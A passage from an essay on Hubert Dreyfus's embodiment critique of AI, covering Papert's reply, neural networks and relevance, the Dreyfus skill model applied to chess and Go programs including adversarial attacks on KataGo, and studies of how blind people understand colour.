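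This is a convincing description of how a room seems to someone who knows it well. Like Merleau-Ponty's description of the organist, it does not explain how the brain makes this possible. Dreyfus accepted that the problem returns when the context changes and something at the edge of the teacher's attention becomes important. He relied on Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that such things "summon" us, and he needed a theory of the brain to explain how.

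### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the MIT laboratory, answered Dreyfus's early papers in a long, angry and unfinished memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that people praised the papers because they liked Dreyfus's conclusions about machines, without caring whether the reasons were good. He said he did not mind the conclusions themselves.

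The most famous part concerns ping-pong. Dreyfus had noticed in 1967 that the laboratory's robot took minutes to pick up a block. He wrote that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations, and that the outlook for ping-pong, where a machine has to finish them before the ball arrives, was "not very promising". Papert explained that the delay came from the robot's electronic eye, a slow model that the researchers had chosen because it was easy to program. They knew that other equipment would reduce the time to a fraction of a second. The same robot had already caught a thrown ball. Papert added that he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke.

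Papert was right about this. Whether an arm can move fast enough to hit a ball is an engineering question, and Merleau-Ponty's account of skill has no bearing on it. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that one of its robot arms could beat beginners at table tennis, though it lost to advanced players. Dreyfus could have made a better point, that people may move differently from the robot. That would be a reason to doubt that the robot resembled a person, but not that it would return the ball.

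Papert also attacked the central premise about determinate data. Dreyfus had written that it was hard to imagine how a computer could use an "underdetermined expectation of the whole" to settle the parts. He had also argued that if each word depends on its context and the context consists of words, the computer would be going in a circle. Papert replied with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

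Neither x nor y can be found without the other, but a computer can solve for both together and get x = 100 and y = 1. Until it does, "x" is determinate as a symbol but not as a number, and Dreyfus had confused these two senses of "determinate". A program by Adolfo Guzman, also at MIT, did something similar with drawings of piled-up blocks. A T-shaped junction between lines could mean several things on its own, so the program combined many such clues to work out which surfaces belonged to which block.

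This is the best objection in the memo, and the later history of speech recognition supports it. A probability of 0.7 that the next word is "milk" is an exact number, but the next word is still uncertain. Dreyfus could still have said that solving two equations is nothing like recognising a voice. But that would be a difference in difficulty, which larger computers and better methods might overcome, whereas he had claimed that no digital computer would.

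Papert called another of Dreyfus's mistakes the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus had complained that a program which leaves out some facts about a race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any bettor who isn't "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective" will also sometimes do worse than another. People overlook relevant facts too, as when they leave towels near flames. If the test is ordinary competence, a program does not fail it just by missing something relevant.

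Papert's memo was less successful on two matters, the body and the future of his own field. He noted that Dreyfus gave two explanations of what people have and computers lack, a body and certain special forms of information processing. He said he would concentrate on the second, and so left most of the case for embodiment unanswered. As for his field, Papert believed that intelligence emerges from a large amount of knowledge and definable operations on it. He thought people who hoped it would come from randomly connected, self-organising machines were romantics, though the networks that now recognise speech start with random connections and organise themselves through training. Papert was right, however, to complain that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do.

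### Dreyfus on the attempts to build Heideggerian AI

By the 1980s, some researchers at MIT were trying to build machines along the lines Dreyfus had recommended. Dreyfus reviewed the results in 2007 and judged each attempt by whether it dealt with the frame problem.

Dreyfus regarded Rodney Brooks's robots, which relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world, as an important advance. But the robots responded only to a fixed set of features, as an ant might, and did not learn. Dreyfus said they avoided the frame problem without solving it, since nothing new could become relevant to them.

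Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Earlier programs would have tracked each block as an object with a position. Pengi responded to roles, such as "the block the player can kick now", which different blocks could fill at different times. Dreyfus thought that Agre had understood something in Heidegger that Dreyfus had missed. A person absorbed in leaving a room responds to the possibility of leaving, without experiencing the door as an object with a function. But Dreyfus called Pengi a dead end, because a rule still dictated each response and the programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter.

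The philosopher Michael Wheeler hoped to combine embodiment with "action-oriented representations", inner states that describe the world only in terms of what to do next. Dreyfus replied that a system with many such representations must find the ones relevant to its present situation, which is the frame problem again. He inferred that skilled coping cannot depend on representations at all.

Dreyfus found more hope in the work of neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded the brain activity of rabbits as they smelled things. According to Freeman, when a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, the success strengthens connections between cells that fired together in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. When the rabbit next meets a similar smell in a similar state, the whole bulb responds, and its activity settles into a pattern much as a ball rolls to the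 bottom of a bowl. The pattern is called an attractor, and the bowl corresponds to its basin of attraction.

Two of Freeman's findings mattered especially to Dreyfus. The pattern depended more on what the smell meant to the rabbit, given its past, than on the chemical itself. And when the rabbit learned a new smell, all the other patterns shifted slightly, including those for unrelated smells. In a conventional computer memory, adding a new item leaves the old ones unchanged. Dreyfus took the shifting patterns to be the physical basis of what Merleau-Ponty called the intentional arc. If each experience changes how everything else affects the animal, the animal does not need to search a list of facts to find what is relevant. He also suggested that while the brain is in one basin, neighbouring basins might still influence it, which would explain how something on the edge of attention can become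 important.

Freeman's account was far from explaining how a person bets on horses. He did not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor, and a rabbit choosing between a carrot and a hiding place has few things to consider. It is also debatable whether the patterns are non-representational. Freeman and Dreyfus denied that they represent carrots, but a pattern that reliably occurs when there is a carrot to eat, and prepares the rabbit to eat it, does much of what a representation is usually expected to do.

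Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer, and in the 2007 paper Dreyfus conceded that such a machine could model the brain's jumps from one attractor to another. In a note he added that the model also needed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from repeated experience to expect rewards and to choose movements that lead to them. He no longer considered digital hardware the obstacle, as he had in 1972, when he thought that only a brain-like analogue computer, which nobody knew how to design, could simulate processes of this kind.

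Dreyfus now saw the body as the obstacle. Freeman's rabbit finds carrots significant because it eats them. For a machine to find the same things significant as people do, Dreyfus argued, its program would have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", with our needs, desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no chance that anyone would build such a model.

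### Networks that learn

Modern language models and speech recognisers are neural networks. Their programmers write the rules for adjusting millions or billions of numerical connections during training, but not the rules for recognising a word or judging what is relevant, so Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules about birthday parties does not apply to them.

They also depend on context in a way Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not. In the sentence "She poured milk from the carton into the jug until it was full," "it" refers to the jug, but if the last word is "empty," "it" refers to the carton. A language model handles such sentences without being given a rule about jugs. As it processes a text, it calculates how strongly each word should affect the interpretation of others, so what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Dreyfus was right that a computer must start from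 determinate elements, in this case a fixed list of words and word fragments with numbers attached, but wrong that their significance has to remain fixed afterwards.

Taylor had said that a punter's knowledge of how people behave is not a set of separate facts stored in his head. The same is true of what a network has learned, which is spread over connections that also serve other purposes. Training on something new can alter the network's responses to what came before, which resembles what Freeman observed in rabbits. A current language model that reads about the jockey's bereavement in a racing preview will readily mention it as a reason for caution, without searching a file of facts about mothers.

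One could therefore see these networks as a success for Dreyfus, who argued that people do not produce intelligent behaviour by applying explicit rules to a database of facts. The machines that finally handled speech and conversation do not work that way either. This supports his criticism of symbolic AI but not his claim about the body, because a network with no body learned the sensitivity to context that he thought only bodies made possible.

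Recent research gives some support to each side. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes inner features that are more than lists of surface traits, which counts against Dreyfus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that a model can explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, which is a reason for caution.

Language models also still had trouble telling which facts were relevant. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Such remarks lowered the scores of every model the researchers tested, in some cases drastically.

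A follower of Dreyfus could say that anyone who has counted fruit knows that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But the models probably knew that too, in that they would have answered correctly if asked. They may have learned from textbooks to assume that any number in an arithmetic problem should be used, a habit that schoolchildren also pick up even though they have bodies. Models have improved a great deal at mathematics since then, so the result is poor evidence for a permanent limit. It does show that a system can be sensitive to context and still misjudge what matters in it.

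A text model also depends on a person or another program to supply the right information. It can identify the obituary as relevant once it is given the text, but Dreyfus's punter comes across it because he reads the paper every morning and cares about his money. Programs that search for information on their own reduce this difference, but they still start from a goal that somebody else gave them. Whether a machine needs concerns of its own is a separate question from whether it can identify what is relevant to ours.

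The remaining claim is that a machine needs our particular body. The argument for it is that any set of examples can be continued in many ways, and people may agree on the natural continuation because they are of similar size, get tired and hungry, and can be hurt by the same things. A learner without those features might generalise in ways that seem bizarre to us. The kiwi answer could be a small case of this.

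But people have written a great deal about what hurts, tires and pleases them. A network trained on this writing can learn that a jockey whose mother has just died may ride badly, and that a flame is dangerous to a towel, even though the network has never been bereaved or burned. Its sense of what matters to people then comes indirectly from their bodies. Dreyfus assumed that a programmer would have to describe the human body and its needs to the machine in detail, and did not consider that the machine might learn the relevant parts from what people have written. Their writing will contain less about things they seldom put into words, such as how much force it takes to open a stuck drawer.

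Dreyfus also described coping from a human point of view, which makes it hard to tell which features of our body he thought essential. Dogs and octopuses cope well with their surroundings, and an octopus has a very different body from ours. His demand for a body makes most sense for a machine that has to act intelligently in our world and find the same things significant as we do. If such a machine kept making a mistake about relevance however much text it read, but stopped once it had hands or something to lose, that would be good evidence that he was right.

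## Chess and Go programs and the limits of expert intuition

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, often used chess to explain what experts can do and rule-following programs cannot. Chess makes a good test because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the mind. If a program without a body beats the best players, then winning at chess doesn't require a body, but the program may not be doing anything like what the players do.

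### The five stages of skill

The brothers set out their model in a 1980 report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities*, which argued that learners rely less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they improve. The stages later got new names. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates each of them with a chess player:

1. A novice follows rules that require no feel for the game. She learns a point value for each piece and exchanges pieces whenever she gains points, so an opponent can trap her by sacrificing something.
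2. An advanced beginner has seen enough games to recognise a weakened king's side, although nobody can define one exactly. She can follow maxims such as "attack a weakened king's side".
3. A competent player notices too many things that might matter, so she chooses a plan. If she decides to attack the king, she ignores weaknesses in her own position.
4. A proficient player, of about master strength, sees at once that she should attack, but still has to calculate how.
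5. An expert sees the move as well.

Stuart Dreyfus writes that an expert normally "does not calculate". He notes that excellent chess players can spend only five to ten seconds on each move without playing much worse, and cites an estimate that they can tell apart about 100,000 types of position.

In the model, the body first matters in the step from competence to proficiency. A competent player has chosen her own plan, so she is elated when it works and feels her mistakes in the pit of her stomach. According to Dreyfus, these feelings strengthen the ways of seeing that succeeded and weaken those that failed, until recognition replaces rules. He thinks proficiency develops "if, and only if" a learner takes in experience in this embodied way, which is a version of the developmental claim. His evidence comes from Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, who stopped improving unless they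 stayed emotionally involved in their work.

To test whether experts calculate, the brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. The result suggests that strong players can find good moves without reasoning in words. But it comes from one player, and adding numbers may not prevent someone from picturing the next few moves.

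The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy say there is no evidence for the Dreyfus model's separate stages. They also point out, according to the encyclopedia article *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, that chess experts often search ahead. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, accept that experts deliberate, but distinguish this from the calculation of less skilled players. The model describes fast chess better than tournament chess, where a grandmaster may spend half an hour working out one sequence of moves.

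### What Hubert Dreyfus predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus ridiculed this forecast in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, he said that no program could beat even a ten-year-old.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960, and that in 1965 no program could beat an amateur. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) gives the passages. He was describing existing programs and did not predict that a computer would never beat the world champion.

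Dreyfus did, however, argue that programs were using the wrong method. He said a good player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, whereas a digital computer can only count out moves and replies. In the 1972 book he added that the best program of the day seemed to have stopped improving, which he thought was to be expected given the limits of digital computers. He was right to doubt Simon's date, which was thirty years too early, but wrong to expect progress to stall.

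That program was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT with help from Donald Eastlake. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* describes it as the first program to play in human tournaments and receive a rating. It lost four games and drew one in its first tournament, according to the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology. Dreyfus played it in 1967 and lost. He called himself a rank amateur, but the chess coach who annotated the game thinks he was a beginner. The result is therefore weak evidence about computers and expertise, though it did show that his description of the 1965 programs was out of date.

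### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second and rated them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. The Computer History Museum treats its victory as a milestone of symbolic AI. The victory refuted the claim that computers could not match expert performance in chess, but it did not refute the account of expert intuition, because Deep Blue won by counting out moves. After the match, Dreyfus said that a computer could win at chess because the game is cut off from the rest of life, so a machine could in principle work through all its possibilities.

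Go was harder for this method. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for rating positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that learned first from games between strong human players and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. AlphaGo astonished the commentators with the 37th move of the second game. Its network had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play that move.

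AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 28 and drew 72. Critics objected that DeepMind had run Stockfish with unfavourable settings. In a longer match, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest.

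### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and suggests what to play by giving each legal move a probability. It also rates the position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It computes the probabilities and the rating in a single pass, without looking ahead.

A tree search then tests the proposals. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network rates this position, and the program includes the rating in a running average for each move that led there. During training it repeated this 800 times before each move. To decide which move to follow next, it picks the one with the highest score. Leaving out a constant,

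score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average rating so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has passed through the position, and n is how often it has tried this move.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. The network gave a pawn capture a probability of 0.7, and the capture's average rating after 80 tries is 0.1. It gave a queen retreat a probability of 0.1, but the retreat's average after 5 tries is 0.3. The capture scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.19, and the retreat scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.47, so the search tries the retreat next. If the retreat keeps doing well, it will become the most-tried move, and the program will play it.

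The network starts with random connections and learns from games the program plays against itself. A training procedure adjusts the connections to bring the probabilities closer to how often the search tried each move, and the ratings closer to the final results. If the search favoured the queen retreat, the network will propose similar retreats more readily. Better proposals improve the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in training.

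### Is this intuition?

The network's single pass resembles what the Dreyfus brothers say an expert does, which is to go from a whole position to a move, from experience, without applying any stated rule. Such a network can also play well without search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo, a Go program built like AlphaZero, matches a top-100 European player with its search switched off. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a chess network that reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people without searching, although it had learned from positions that Stockfish had rated by searching. These networks are better evidence than Kaplan's games that strong play doesn't require calculation, because their programmers know that the networks are not looking ahead.

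At full strength, AlphaZero calculates moves ahead. When it played Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. That is selective for a computer, but a grandmaster considers far fewer. AlphaZero also played 44 million games in training, far more than any grandmaster plays, so people must learn much more from each game.

AlphaZero also has no feelings about winning. Stuart Dreyfus thought a learner needed emotion to strengthen successful ways of seeing, so on his account AlphaZero should not have become proficient. AlphaZero uses the result of each game, recorded as 1, 0 or −1, for this instead. People may learn from their games through elation and remorse, but AlphaZero shows that a learner can reach expert strength without these feelings.

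The Dreyfus brothers did not rule this out for every kind of machine, and they noted that the units inside a neural network need not correspond to features a person would recognise. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although the network was not trained on human games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

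Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They treated a concept as a list of weights, v, that turns the network's activity in a position, z, into a score, v·z. They then searched for weights, most of them zero, that satisfied

v·z(chosen) ≥ v·z(rejected)

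at each step, where "chosen" refers to the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and "rejected" to a worse line. A concept found in this way describes something that increases as a plan unfolds. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way.)

The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving the concept. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

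Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

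In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. A grandmaster called another idea based on the same concept "not natural".

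The study was small and had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is a proof of concept. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss AlphaZero's play as mere computing power, because people who cannot search 80,000 positions per second could apparently learn from it. They also learned from examples without rules, which is how the Dreyfus model says people get beyond competence, and those examples came from a program that had never had a body.

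### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal connections. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

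The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to rescue the ring before it is one move from capture. Human experts learned this strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

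Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, including one by KataGo's developers, who had already added ring positions to its training games. The updated program beat the original attacker, but one of the new attackers the researchers trained won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of its games at a lower search setting.

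For the second repair, the researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games against the final defender, using less than 5% as much computing for training as the defender had. It won less often when the defender searched more. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a type first developed for images, but ring attacks beat that too. The researchers suspect that the fault lies in self-play, because games between copies of the same program may never expose that its way of judging a group's safety fails for rings.

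A follower of Dreyfus could say that KataGo never understood capture, since anyone who does will see that a surrounded ring is in danger. This is a fair objection to calling KataGo's skill understanding, if understanding means grasping a concept, but it doesn't show that a body would help. Experienced players can easily explain the defence to novices in words, so a rule of the kind the Dreyfus brothers assigned to beginners protects people where KataGo's trained judgement failed. Human experts also have blind spots, though nobody can search for them by playing a grandmaster repeatedly while his play stays fixed. A more important difference is that a person who has lost one ring can usually recognise the next, whatever its shape.

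### Closed games and open situations

Chess and Go are closed games, with fixed rules, legal moves that can be listed, and agreement on who has won. These programs show that, in such games, a player without a body can reach expert level by recognising good moves. The ring attacks don't change this conclusion, because KataGo still beats human professionals in ordinary games. The developmental claim also fails for this skill, since AlphaZero acquired it without sensing or moving anything.

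The main reply, which Dreyfus gave after Deep Blue's victory, is that a chess program doesn't have to work out what is relevant to its situation. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, gave it the board, the legal moves and the aim. A chess teacher playing a nervous eight-year-old may decide to overlook a blunder, or stop the game because the child is about to cry, and the position on the board doesn't contain the information needed for either decision.

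This reply is reasonable, but it abandons part of Dreyfus's original argument. He had used chess to illustrate how people pick out what matters, and AlphaZero learns which features of a board matter for the next move. Its successor MuZero, from 2019, learned to plan without being given the rules for its search, though the rules it had to learn stayed the same from game to game. These programs don't test whether a machine can judge relevance when nobody has settled in advance which facts could count, as in the frame problem.

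One way to test the reply is to try programs in progressively more open situations. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary language. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games. This result extends the success of bodiless programs to a game with open conversation, but Diplomacy still has a fixed board and a winner. Nursing, which Stuart Dreyfus used to support his model, would be a harder test. A program would read the same notes and monitor readings as experienced nurses and identify which patient needed attention first, including in situations its designers had not foreseen.

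If bodiless programs matched the nurses in such cases, even when testers looked for the programs' weaknesses, the closed rules of chess would not explain AlphaZero's success. If the programs failed more often as situations became more open, Dreyfus's reply would gain support, but the failures might only reflect missing information or too little practice. To show that the lack of a body caused them, researchers would have to give two programs the same information and amount of training, let only one learn by sensing and acting, and find that only that program stopped making the mistakes.

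## People who learned without the usual body or senses

Madeleine J. was 60 when she came to St Benedict's Hospital, near New York, in 1980. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, which caused involuntary movements in both hands. Her family had looked after her at home all her life. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described her in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), found her eloquent and unusually well read. He assumed that she knew Braille, but she couldn't read it because she could do nothing with her hands. She knew books only from recordings and from people who read to her.

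This puzzled Sacks, since her hands were only mildly spastic. She could feel a light touch on them but could not identify anything he placed in them. He suspected that her family had done so much for her that she had never learned to use her hands, and he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach now and then. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out, found a bagel and put it in her mouth. After that she wanted to handle everything. At first she had to work out what she was holding from its features (a fork was long and flat with several sharp points), but soon she recognised objects at once, which Schneider could no longer do. She asked for clay, and within a year people in the area knew her as a sculptor.

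Madeleine could talk sensibly about the world for decades before she could tell a fork from a spoon by touch, so she seems to be a counterexample to the developmental claim. Whether she is one depends on how much bodily sensing and acting the claim requires.

### The dispute between Collins and Dreyfus

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, used Madeleine's case against Dreyfus. He agreed that a language reflects the bodies of its speakers. Dreyfus had pointed out that chairs would not be for sitting on if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, and such a community would probably have no word for "chair". But it doesn't follow that every English speaker needs knees that bend. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's book on computers, accused him of attributing a group's characteristics to every member. Collins thought that Madeleine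 had learned the language of people who walk, look and grasp by talking with them, and that socialisation mattered more to her understanding than her body did.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was embodied. She had physical and emotional feelings, her body had an inside and an outside, and she moved and was moved around in the world. He thought this let her empathise with other people and, to some extent, share their way of dealing with things. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Selinger and Mix also argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment, and Collins answered them in *The trouble with Madeleine* (2004).

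Dreyfus was right that Madeleine had bodily experience. She must have felt hunger and the weight of a blanket, and she controlled her lips and tongue well enough to speak fluently. But his reply creates a problem for his own theory that understanding depends on skilled coping, such as reaching for a glass or finding a way across a room, because Madeleine had done very little of that. Either feelings and being carried about are enough for people to learn to talk intelligently about the world, without most of the skills he and Merleau-Ponty described, or he needs another explanation of her fluency.

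Collins also has a difficulty, because this case doesn't show how much of a body someone needs in order to join a conversation in the first place. A baby who felt no hunger or discomfort might have nothing to talk about with her parents. Sacks's account of Madeleine is a portrait rather than a test of what she knew, so we have no record of whether she could have said which way to turn a wide table to get it through a door.

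### Talking about a practice and being able to do it

Collins distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building and running a detector in physics. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as practitioners do, without being able to do it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time, and it includes things practitioners seldom write down, such as whose results nobody trusts. Collins thought he had interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics after years of studying the physicists who were trying to detect the waves.

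Collins and his colleagues tested this with an imitation game, based on Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, a fellow member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. In a test published in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions. Another physicist and Collins each answered them, and nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not decide which answers were Collins's, and the other two picked him as the real physicist.

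The team also asked colour-blind people to pretend to see colours normally, and people with normal colour vision to pretend to be colour-blind. The colour-blind players were much harder to detect. Collins expected this, because colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colours, whereas few people with normal vision have spent long among the colour-blind. Both groups had to pretend, so a general talent for bluffing cannot easily explain the difference.

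The gravitational-wave result comes from nine judges assessing one sociologist's answers to seven questions. The answers were written, a format that should show interactional expertise at its best, and Collins could not have passed as a physicist if the judges had asked him to align a faulty mirror. Even so, Selinger accepted in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), an exchange with Dreyfus and Collins, that the evidence about learning through language was valuable.

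Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima objected that people like Collins learn partly from being physically close to the work. A sociologist who visits a laboratory for years sees the equipment and the tired faces, and also hears what people say. Collins (2016) replied that "physical contiguity" was ambiguous and had no bearing on interactional expertise. His critics have a point about his own case, since he did not learn physics from talk alone. A better test would use a subject that some people cannot sense at all.

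### What people born blind know about colour

Blind people can feel the shape of a banana, but nothing they can touch or hear corresponds to its yellow colour. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described their texture.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that only eyes can perceive colours, and that physical objects have colours but ideas do not. When adults told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. She took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her, but she had also learned that other people look with their eyes.

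For *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 19 sighted adults on more than simple facts about colour. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes the three experiments. The researchers first asked for the usual colours of 54 kinds of object, and whether two examples of each would probably match. Only half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with almost all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

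The researchers then described an imaginary island whose inhabitants used unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supplied power, so participants could not rely on remembered facts. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements about whether the next gem would be green too. The two groups also gave similar explanations for why things had the colours they did. For objects whose colour has a purpose, about half of each group mentioned cultural convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

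Bedny said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. The results look more like the reverse of Locke's assumption that a blind person would pick up isolated facts and miss the deeper understanding.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, studied how blind people might work out what they have not been told. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, one object was of a kind whose makers have a reason to use many colours. Both groups gave those objects more colours,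 and by the same amount. The estimates also closely followed a separate group's ratings of how useful colours would be to each object, with correlations of 0.84 for sighted and 0.82 for blind participants. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

Blind and sighted people seem to have reached these answers differently, judging by the reasons they gave. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Sighted people's answers also matched one another more closely than they matched blind people's, probably because sighted people could remember what particular objects looked like.

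These studies are strong evidence against the developmental claim for one sense of understanding. People who have never seen a colour can explain and predict how colours vary, including for objects that nobody has described to them. The studies don't show that a blind person knows what yellow looks like. Some associations that seem to come from seeing are also weaker in blind people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

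### Furry hippos and the shape of an ostrich

Bedny's group had found larger gaps in an earlier study, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They then measured how similar the two groups' piles were and how easy each feature was to put into words. The index they used for the second measure is higher when sighted people describe their piles in fewer words and agree on the words.

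| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on the colour of animals. If they learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is easier to say that a polar bear is white than to describe its outline. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it has a red breast.

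The mistakes fit this explanation well. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference worked better than looking for sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted ones said they have skin.

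Critics offered another explanation of the colour result. After analysing film subtitles, they argued that sighted people's everyday speech is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. People rarely mention that a polar bear is white, because their listeners can see it. The table doesn't rule this out, since it shows how easily people *can* describe a colour, not how often they do. This explanation would also account for the bananas. But it does not explain the particular mistakes blind people made about ostriches and hippos, and inference from kind does.

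The researchers recruited the blind participants at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind. These participants averaged more than 15 years of education, so they may have known more about animals than blind people in general do. More than 30% of them gave answers about size, height, shape and texture that the researchers could not distinguish from those of sighted people, so blindness did not set a fixed limit on what a person could learn.

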